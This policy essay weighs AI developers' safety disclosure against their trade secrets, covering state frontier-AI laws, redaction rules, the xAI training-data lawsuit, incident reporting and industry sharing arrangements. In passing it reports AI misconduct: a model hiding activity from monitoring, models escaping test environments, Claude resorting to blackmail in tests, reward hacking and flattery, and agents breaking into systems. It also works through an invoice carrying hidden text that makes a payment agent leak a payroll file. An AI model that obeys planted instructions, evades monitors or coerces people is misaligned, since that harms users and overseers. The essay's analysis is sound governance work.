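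The RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of this text. The governor signed the new version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and lets a new state office add reporting duties. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets a 72-hour deadline. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The California State Assembly considered a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them.

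The EU system gives the regulator more information but may give the public less. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. These companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm.

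### Who checks what a developer removes

The three state laws have almost identical redaction clauses. A developer may make redactions "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. None of the three laws defines a trade secret or requires a developer to get approval before redacting.

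| Law | Who decides what to remove | Must the developer explain? | Who has access to the full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | The developer | Yes, in the published document | The developer |
| New York | The developer | Yes, in the published document | The developer |
| Illinois | The developer | Yes, in the published document | The developer and its auditor |
| EU code | The developer | The code does not require a public explanation | The developer and the AI Office |

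California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could presumably argue that excessive redactions make a document non-compliant, but would first have to suspect a problem from the developer's own description of what it removed. Europe's medicines regulator reviews drug companies' commercial redactions before publication and can reject them, but the state laws give no official that role.

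Illinois comes closest to providing a check on redactions. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. It must also assess whether the developer complied with the section that contains the redaction clause, so it could object to an unnecessary redaction. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. These precautions are sensible, but the developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It can also redact the audit report before sending it to the state, so Illinois officials may see less than the auditor does.

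Suppose a developer's risk report contains this passage: "We trained the model on 40,000 simulated break-ins. Its success rate on our hacking tests rose from 20% to 60%. Our monitoring missed one in 50 of its attempts to hide what it was doing." The developer could probably remove the first sentence as a trade secret, because a rival might copy the training. The success rate reveals much less about how to build the model. The last sentence is safety information, but the developer might remove it on cybersecurity grounds, since an attacker would like to know how often the monitoring fails. The trade-secret exception may therefore limit safety disclosure less than the security exceptions do.

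Anthropic has published redacted risk reports. It says it withholds some of its safety work because of potential misuse and commercial sensitivity, which are similar to the grounds in the state laws. Since February 2026, its policy has been to let outside reviewers see risk reports with few or no redactions in some circumstances.

However, a developer may not need to redact much. SB 53 requires a description of its approach and summaries of its assessments, so the developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary instead of redacting it. It doesn't have to tell readers about the omission, provided the summary isn't materially misleading. Requiring every developer to report a set list of results would probably reveal more than a stricter redaction clause.

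Employees can report some of what the documents leave out. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law, a situation that federal trade-secret immunity does not cover. But the protection applies only to employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from it.

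### How the California Report used other industries

SB 53 drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The report argued for disclosure partly by citing industries that had hidden what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

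Bommasani and colleagues' other main example of concealment is the energy industry. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should use companies' expertise but have independent experts check their claims.

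These cases are good evidence that companies will hide a hazard when disclosing it would reduce sales, but weaker evidence about trade secrets, because a cigarette maker could admit that smoking causes cancer without revealing how it blends tobacco. Bommasani and colleagues also chose cases in which secrecy had done great harm, though they cautioned that AI developers' motives may differ from those of oil and tobacco companies.

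They cited building codes, pesticide rules and seat belts, which by one official estimate have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year, to show that regulation doesn't have to ruin an industry. But a car maker can fit seat belts without revealing any secrets. Pesticides are a closer comparison because their makers must submit safety studies, yet the discussion of pesticides omits Monsanto's fight over the publication of such studies.

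On trade secrets, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that developers publish what their competitors already know and give more sensitive information to the government, if it can keep the information secure. The principle is good but hard to apply, because neither developers nor regulators can be sure what competitors know. Bommasani and colleagues also thought developers disclosed so little that they could publish more before facing a trade-off with secrecy. In 2024, developers scored an average of only 31% for transparency about how they reduced risks. That suggests they could have disclosed more, though it doesn't show that every further disclosure would leave trade secrets safe.

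They also recommended requiring developers to report incidents, letting users report voluntarily, and starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 largely follows this advice. But they also suggested letting agencies share anonymized findings with other developers who could benefit. SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other developers. A developer whose system has the same fault might have to wait for the yearly summary to learn about the incident.

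### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose information much closer to know-how. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop them, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). xAI sued three days before the law took effect.

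xAI's property argument is that its datasets, and the way it uses them, are trade secrets. They are "valuable precisely because they are not public", it wrote in the complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. If publication destroys that value, xAI argues, the state has taken its property, much as Monsanto claimed about its pesticide data. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, by forcing it to make statements it would rather not make.

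In March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal declined to block California's AI training data transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret. But he found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. The EU's highest court had similarly expected drug companies to explain how releasing particular passages would harm them. A company in xAI's position has to describe its secret in enough detail to convince a judge, but it can ask to do so under seal.

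The speech question was harder. AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public instead of reporting to the government. Unless such a requirement regulates commercial speech, courts in the Ninth Circuit generally apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). The judge agreed with the state that the information could help consumers decide whether to trust a model, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

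xAI appealed. In May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied on July 15 that facts which help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The appeal was still pending a week later, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief in favour of transparency. The March order is therefore only a preliminary ruling on whether the law can operate in the meantime.

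xAI's property argument against AB 2013 would be weaker against safety disclosure rules, because a developer can remove its trade secrets from the documents that SB 53 requires, while AB 2013 has no trade-secret exception. A developer that writes a risk report now also knows the disclosure rules in advance, and such knowledge counted against Monsanto.

The speech argument might be stronger against SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues noted that courts are more likely to uphold disclosure rules when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A list of datasets is mostly factual, but deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes judgement. A safety framework is also less obviously meant to help consumers choose a product. If xAI wins its speech claim, SB 53's requirements to publish frameworks and risk summaries will probably be more vulnerable than its requirement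 to report incidents, which companies do in confidence to the government.

### The Medicare portal incident

In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on September 10. SB 53 was in force and covered OpenAI, while the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. All three define a critical safety incident as one of these events:

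- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

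An AI agent could enter a health portal without permission and read thousands of private records, and the incident could still fall outside all of these definitions. Unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous, only the last definition could plausibly apply to the Medicare incident, and only if a model had also deceived OpenAI.

OpenAI told Australia about the incident on September 10. If the incident did qualify, a 72-hour limit would have expired by September 3, even if OpenAI learned of it as late as August 31. California's 15-day limit would have expired before September 10 only if OpenAI had discovered the incident before August 26.

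But these reports would have gone to state officials in the US. None of the three laws contains a general duty to tell the owner of an affected system. The California and Illinois laws don't list foreign governments among those to whom officials may forward a report. New York's office may, but need not, forward one to "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a serious invasion of privacy. The code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and that deadline would have passed by September 5 at the latest. But the report would have gone to European authorities, and it is doubtful that an incident confined to Australia would count.

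So probably none of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The draft rules of the Shared AI Findings Exchange would have required this if an AI system had entered the portal without authorisation, because members would have to warn affected organisations as soon as possible. Legislators could add the same duty without making companies reveal much know-how. The portal's operator would need to know when an agent got in, what it did and whether it copied any records, but not how OpenAI had trained the model.

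## Whether AI safety knowledge can be separated from capability know-how

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, other developers may need to know more about it than the victim does, because the cause may lie in how the agent's developer trained it. The argument that AI companies can share safety knowledge and still keep their know-how secret runs as follows:

1. Safety knowledge describes how models fail and how to prevent it.
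2. A developer can describe failures and remedies without revealing how it makes its models capable.
3. Rivals can profit only from knowing how to make models capable.
4. So a developer can share safety knowledge at little commercial cost.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar argument. It proposes that developers tell one another about risks, incidents and safeguards, but tell only governments how they build their models. An incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

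### Where the argument is weak

Safety knowledge consists largely of failures and remedies, but remedies differ in whether they change the product a company sells. A chemical company can fix a sticking relief valve with a new seal without changing its chemicals, but fixing an AI model's misbehavior often means changing the model, which is the developer's product.

Whether a developer can describe a failure without giving away know-how depends on what caused it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish causes in an agent's surroundings, such as a web page with malicious instructions, from causes in the system itself, such as its training data. (They also consider errors in how the agent understands its task or makes decisions, which the other causes help to produce.) A developer can warn others about the web page without mentioning how it trained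 the agent, but this is harder to avoid when explaining a flaw in the training data.

A rough explanation can still be useful. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, including better use of user feedback, had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. Other developers could learn from this to test such changes together, without learning how to build GPT-4o. But a rival would have needed more detail to check whether its own training had the same flaw.

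Kolt and colleagues use categories that overlap. They would let only governments see how a developer uses human feedback in training, but they would give rivals a detailed explanation of its alignment techniques, and human feedback is one of the main alignment techniques. Similarly, only governments would see the list of biology papers in the training data, but rivals would learn which dangerous papers the developer had decided to leave out. They acknowledge that the categories are hard to disentangle but don't offer a precise rule for separating them.

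Rivals can profit from safety knowledge as well as capability know-how, because customers also pay for reliability. *On closed door AI safety research* gives the example of a method that stops reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. A model that doesn't cheat is both safer and a better product. One reader of the essay replied that customers have little reason to care whether their supplier raises the risk of a global catastrophe, since everyone shares that risk whichever supplier they choose. If so, companies should lose the least competitive advantage by sharing knowledge that helps only against catastrophes. But many methods that help against catastrophes also prevent everyday failures.

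### Six kinds of safety knowledge

Developers worry that if they share safety information, rivals might use it to win customers and malicious readers might use it to do harm.

| Kind of knowledge | What a rival could learn | What a malicious reader could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident facts | That a product failed, and which tools it was using | Which attack worked |
| Threat reports | How the company monitors its users | How to avoid detection |
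| Evaluation methods and results | How to get more out of a model, and how good the company's next one is | Which model would help him most |
| Safeguards | How to block misuse without annoying customers | Where the gaps are |
| Training methods that shape behaviour | How to make a model more useful | Little, unless he can retrain a model |
| Findings about model internals | Possible ways to make a model work better | What to alter to remove a model's refusals, if he has its weights |

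Shared safety information could help criminals or commercial rivals, and these risks need different remedies. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that works on every company's models. It can safely tell its rivals, who also want to block the jailbreak, but it shouldn't tell the public until they have blocked it. If the developer instead finds a training method that makes models both safer and more useful, the main risk is that a rival with a large data centre will use it, since a typical criminal can't afford to. A promise to use information only for safety, like the one in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, might restrain the rival but wouldn't restrain a criminal.

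Delaying publication also works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a jailbreak and then publish it. If the company has let people download the weights, it can't fix their copies, so the jailbreak may remain dangerous for as long as people use those copies.

A safety test measures a model without improving it, but sharing the test's methods can reveal capability know-how. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do have to get its best performance out of it, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the methods for doing this can improve products too. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The instruction is useful in safety tests, and some developers have since built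 it into their models' standing instructions. A developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing a test's results and keeping the method for getting the best performance secret, but outsiders will then find the results harder to check.

### What happened with human feedback

The best-known example of safety research that improved products is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to a backflip. A model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions were used as the reward for training the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

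OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The training made the model better at following instructions, which was both a safety goal and what customers wanted. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

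Later work found that the method fixed less than it had seemed to. According to research that Ezell and colleagues cite, the training can teach a model to flatter, because people sometimes reward wrong answers that agree with them. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests when it rewards refusing malicious ones. Models trained with human feedback also remained vulnerable to jailbreaks.

It is hard to see how OpenAI and DeepMind could have shared the safety part of this work and kept the rest. They could have withheld their data and code, but the central idea, learning what people want from the comparisons they make, was both the safety technique and the commercial discovery. Publishing it gave other safety researchers an important tool and helped start a profitable race to build chatbots. *On closed door AI safety research* treats the method as a grey area for this reason, and it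 is difficult to say whether publishing it made the world safer on balance.

### The "Safetywashing" study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this overlap is across a wide range of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For 26 chat models, they combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

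| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
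| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A developer could therefore raise its score on those benchmarks by building a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

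Some of the overlap between safety and capability comes from how researchers measure safety, as two measures of calibration show. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90%, while model B is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and lower is better. A scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and B scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A's score is better only because A is right more often. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but one form of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

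The study is good evidence that many supposed safety scores measure something other than safety. It is weaker evidence about what a developer would lose by sharing its research, because it compared whole models, not techniques. More capable models may do well on TruthfulQA simply because they know more facts, but that doesn't mean every method for making models truthful would help a rival build a more capable one. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a developer would lose nothing by sharing. A better defence against jailbreaks might add nothing to a rival's capability score but still help the rival win customers. The study also left out research on model internals, for which it found no well-established benchmarks.

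The models in the study are now far behind the best ones, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but later evidence fits the general pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study of AI insurance, reports that scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty have risen with each generation of models, while agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also found, when they tested each other's models in 2025, that greater capability had not eliminated flattery, which suggests that at least some safety problems need work of their own.

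### Evidence that some knowledge can be separated

Countries have shared safety technology with their enemies. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides benefited from preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

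They then ask where rival states, such as the United States and China, could work together on AI safety. They examine four areas of research and consider four risks in each: that joint work would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm. They judge two areas to be easier than the others:

- **Verification** means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The checkers mostly confirm something that the company has already stated, although inspectors in a data centre might also see how its security works.
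- **Protocols** are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly set down what all the parties already know.

Shared infrastructure is harder because computers and software for safety research can also serve other research. Joint evaluations are also harder because they may reveal methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and some, such as tests of hacking skills, may involve national secrets.

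These judgements are reasonable, but they rest on argument and a few historical cases rather than a trial. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, but a developer with a dangerous flaw in its training needs information it doesn't already have. Companies also differ from states in that they can sue a partner that breaks a contract but compete for the same customers every day.

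*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic about incident data. It argues that much of this data is less sensitive than data about cyberattacks, because facts such as how often a model makes things up or a safety filter fails can't help attackers or identify anyone. This is convincing for made-up answers but doubtful for filters, since an attacker choosing between five services would like to know which filter fails most often. The claim also leaves out rivals, who could use a company's high failure rate in their advertising.

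The study's lead author works for a company that insures AI and would benefit from pooled data. But the study also predicts that some data will be hard to collect, because developers will withhold near misses that could hurt their reputation unless the law requires disclosure.

Full reports on individual incidents are more sensitive than failure rates. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report should contain after an attack on an AI agent. The list includes the agent's memory, tools and messages, and a record of its actions. The experts also warned that reports could leak private data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. The second risk is serious because attackers could use a shared store of unrepaired flaws.

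### Do the laboratories hoard safety research?

*On closed door AI safety research* argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to keep important safety findings to themselves. A company might want to be the only one that customers regard as safe, or to be ready for strict laws before its competitors are. It might also hide a safety technique that it finds too expensive to use, to avoid being asked why it doesn't use it. The essay expresses confidence that companies keep some safety research internal, but it calls its account of their motives partly speculative.

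Staff accounts differ on how much safety research AI companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former researchers said that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that its policy was to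 publish safety research even at a commercial cost, although it didn't publish everything.

Much safety work probably goes unpublished for more mundane reasons. A good paper takes months to write, and many safety improvements are small pieces of engineering that no journal would publish.

The companies' best defence is that some findings are dangerous to publish. This is clearly true of a jailbreak that still works on a capable model, and plausibly true of research that would speed up AI development everywhere. One commenter on the essay thinks much of the laboratories' safety work is research of the second kind, because methods for supervising models that are better than people at a task also help to train such models. Ren and colleagues' results give this some support, since GPQA and QuALITY, two benchmarks that researchers use to study such supervision, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%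 with general capability.

Another, much weaker argument for secrecy is that models may learn to misbehave from being trained on research about misbehaving models. Alex Turner, who named this effect, doubts that withholding the research would make much difference, because the training data contains trillions of words. Developers can also filter such papers out.

A dangerous finding may need to be kept from the public, but the danger is usually a poor reason to withhold it from other developers' safety teams. If a company withholds the finding from everyone, including rivals who have promised to protect it and governments with secure systems, danger alone doesn't explain the secrecy. The company may doubt that its rivals can keep the finding secret, or fear that they will use it to speed up their own AI development. But concern about the pace of AI development is harder to believe if the company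 uses the finding to improve its own products.

The Forum's agreement doesn't settle the matter. According to the essay, the agreement doesn't appear to require members to share remedies, so a member can comply fully and still keep its best safety methods secret.

The charge that AI companies hoard research seems partly justified, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much important research they withhold. Public criticism also discourages openness. According to another reader of the essay, many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in tests. A company that had run the same test and said nothing would have avoided the criticism.

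### An agent incident, field by field

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the payroll file to an outside address. The agent sends the file, leaking the bank details of 400 employees.

The developer investigates and finds that the agent had access to the payroll, which it didn't need, and that a security scanner had read only the visible part of the invoice. The training had also rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, which made it less likely to question odd instructions. The developer retrains the agent on 30,000 simulated invoices, some with hidden instructions. The agent now obeys such instructions in 1% of tests, down from 12%. Its success rate on ordinary office tasks also rises, from 70% to 76%.

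| Part of the report | What the developer should do | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened, when, and the harm | Publish without the firm's name | It reveals almost no know-how |
| The agent's access to the payroll | Publish | Other firms can remove such access the same day |
| The exact hidden text | Share with other developers, and publish after repairs | Criminals could copy it |
| Why the scanner missed it | Share with other developers, and publish after repairs | Other scanners may have the same gap |
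| The full log of the agent's actions and reasoning | Keep, but show it to investigators | It contains private data and the developer's own instructions to the agent |
| The cause in training | Publish in general terms and keep the exact reward formula | Others can check whether they also reward speed |
| Test results before and after the repair | Publish | Customers and other developers can see whether it worked |
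| The simulated invoices | Share a sample under a use restriction and keep the rest | They also make an agent better at its job |

Ezell and colleagues similarly separate what a developer should put in a report from what it should keep for investigators who ask. The second group matters because the agent's reasoning, recorded in the log, may be the only way to find out why it obeyed, and public databases of AI incidents seldom include such reasoning. An investigator could read the log in private and publish a short timeline, but only if the log still exists. EU rules require companies to keep logs for some AI systems for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attack that builds up slowly might go unnoticed for longer than that.

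The simulated invoices are the hardest part to deal with. If the developer gives a rival all 30,000 for safety work only, the rival's agent will probably get better at office tasks too, even if the rival keeps to that restriction. A sample of 200 invoices would let the rival test its agent without giving it enough to train on. Even then, the rival can learn from the published results that retraining works, and write its own invoices.

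### Comparison with crashes and chemicals

Crash reports on driverless cars divide in much the same way, and the diagnosis is again the hardest part to share. The invoices play the same role for the AI developer as the images that a car company adds to its training data after a crash.

The developer can show its log to investigators and withhold it from rivals, much as a chemical plant shows secret process details to its own safety staff but not to outsiders. But the developer's fix is harder to share than the chemical company's, because a rival that copies the training gets an agent that is more capable as well as safer. The chemical company's better seal would make a rival's valve safer without revealing anything about the solvent.

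AI developers have an advantage over chemical companies because they may not need to keep their data secret for as long. A good solvent recipe can stay valuable for decades, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that data about AI agents will lose its value within months because the technology changes so quickly. If that is right, the developer could release the rest of its invoices after a year and lose little. But other developers would have gone without them in the meantime, and by then their agents might be failing in different ways.

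## Whether the conditions behind these arrangements hold for AI

People who want AI developers to share safety information often cite aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, gave airlines as a precedent for his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum looks to both industries for ways to organise the flow of information. Their argument is an analogy:

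1. Sharing safety information made flying and nuclear power safer.
2. AI developers resemble airlines and nuclear operators in whatever made sharing work.
3. So sharing will probably make AI safer too.

Sharing safety information plausibly made these industries safer, although nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from sharing. It is harder to defend the premise that AI is similar enough for the same methods to work. Nuclear operators may police one another because an accident at one plant harms them all. If so, the fact that AI models may also be dangerous doesn't show that AI developers would do the same.

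In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry consortia, such as the Forum, and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing AI because these initiatives use developers' own expertise and resources.

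That conclusion is modest and probably right. But Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which consortia were key to improving safety, so their comparison can't show what makes a consortium fail. The chemical industry's incident database and the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety are also voluntary, but there is much less evidence that they have worked. Airlines and nuclear operators also had powerful regulators behind their voluntary programs.

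The industries covered so far suggest six conditions that made sharing work:

| Condition | Arrangement that depends on it | Does it hold for AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies suffer from one another's accidents | INPO's peer evaluation of nuclear plants | For a catastrophe, but less for ordinary failures |
| They do not compete on what they share | Airlines' pooled data | For most warnings, but not for many remedies |
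| Their equipment is similar enough for lessons to carry over | Nuclear event reports and offshore failure statistics | Yes, but lessons go out of date quickly |
| People who report have protection | Pilots' reports to NASA | Only in part |
| Someone can penalise a laggard | INPO, with the NRC and an insurer behind it | Weakly |
| A neutral body holds the data | NASA, MITRE and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Not yet |

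### Common fate and competition

Nuclear operators police one another largely because, as Rees argued, an accident at one plant threatens them all. AI developers may be in a similar position. In an essay of September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and urged the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) publicly agreed with him the same day. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the attack a wake-up call for the industry.

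But the immediate consequences fell mainly on OpenAI, which paused some of its training. After Three Mile Island, utilities across the US cancelled dozens of planned reactors and the NRC tightened its rules for everyone. President Trump, by contrast, responded to Amodei's essay by calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor operators contribute to the cost of one another's accidents. A customer who loses confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day, whereas most electricity customers in 1979 could not change supplier. A catastrophe would probably hurt every AI developer, but most of the incidents that developers could report are ordinary failures, which may help the competitors of the company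 responsible.

Lehane's comparison with airlines depends more on whether companies compete on what they share. Airlines don't design their aircraft, so an airline that reports a faulty sensor reveals a problem with the manufacturer's product and little about its own business. An AI developer designs its model and usually runs it as well. A closer comparison would be Boeing and Airbus pooling reports on their flight-control software. AI developers can still warn one another about a jailbreak or a gap in a test environment without revealing much. They have more to lose by sharing a fix that changes how they train a model, because the same training often makes the model more useful.

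### Whether one developer's lessons help another

The nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island that a near miss at one plant can predict an accident at another, at least when the reactors are alike. Leading AI models are alike in many ways. A jailbreak for one often works on others, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models get out of test environments. An early warning from any of them could have helped the rest.

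Lessons about AI safety may not stay useful for long, however. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) considers aviation and clinical research useful but imperfect models for AI. AI capabilities change so quickly that what an audit before release needs to assess keeps changing. People also disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about a clinical trial's outcome or an aircraft's airworthiness. An oil company can use a study of valve failures from 2017 to 2024 because it may still have the same type of valve, whereas a study of AI agents over seven years would mostly describe models no longer in use.

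AI developers also differ from airlines in why they need pooled data. A single airline may see a one-in-a-million fault only once in several years. If a developer's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day (an invented figure), such a fault would occur about ten times a day, and the developer could notice it without its rivals' data if it monitored its agents properly. Rivals could help more by describing failures that the developer hadn't thought to look for, or a rare and severe one that appeared in a single test. Detailed accounts of a few incidents would therefore probably help developers more than industry totals, but they are harder to share without revealing know-how.

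### Protection and penalties

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA can avoid a penalty for it. AI developers get less in return for reporting. California keeps their incident reports out of public records and protects some safety staff from retaliation, but it hasn't promised to waive penalties for near misses that companies report voluntarily. The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange has no safe harbour either. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over an alleged 80 incidents. The lawsuit may be justified, but it gives other developers a reason not to report incidents. Lawmakers could copy aviation's penalty waiver, which excludes accidents and crimes, so a developer would get no protection for an incident that hurt someone.

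INPO's members also had to worry about being the worst in the industry, because INPO, their insurer and the NRC could all put pressure on a weak plant's owner. AI has no comparable system. RAND studied seven US security compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, to find models for AI. It noted that competitive pressure and inconsistent practices raise doubts about self-regulation, but that strict requirements could keep small firms out.

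The Trump administration has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the National Law Review describes. Each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
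2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord contains no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It doesn't define an independent auditor or require companies to publish the results. On December 3, administration officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA, the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but such a company would risk little more than embarrassment.

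State law is somewhat stronger. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, but that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of the large developers the law covers. Developers probably have more to fear from losing customers or facing stricter laws than from the fine.

### A centre to hold the data

Airlines trust MITRE with their data partly because it doesn't compete with or regulate them. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't compete with AI developers either, but its members are the companies whose failures it would need to record. The planned Standards Authority would have a similar problem because three developers are setting it up.

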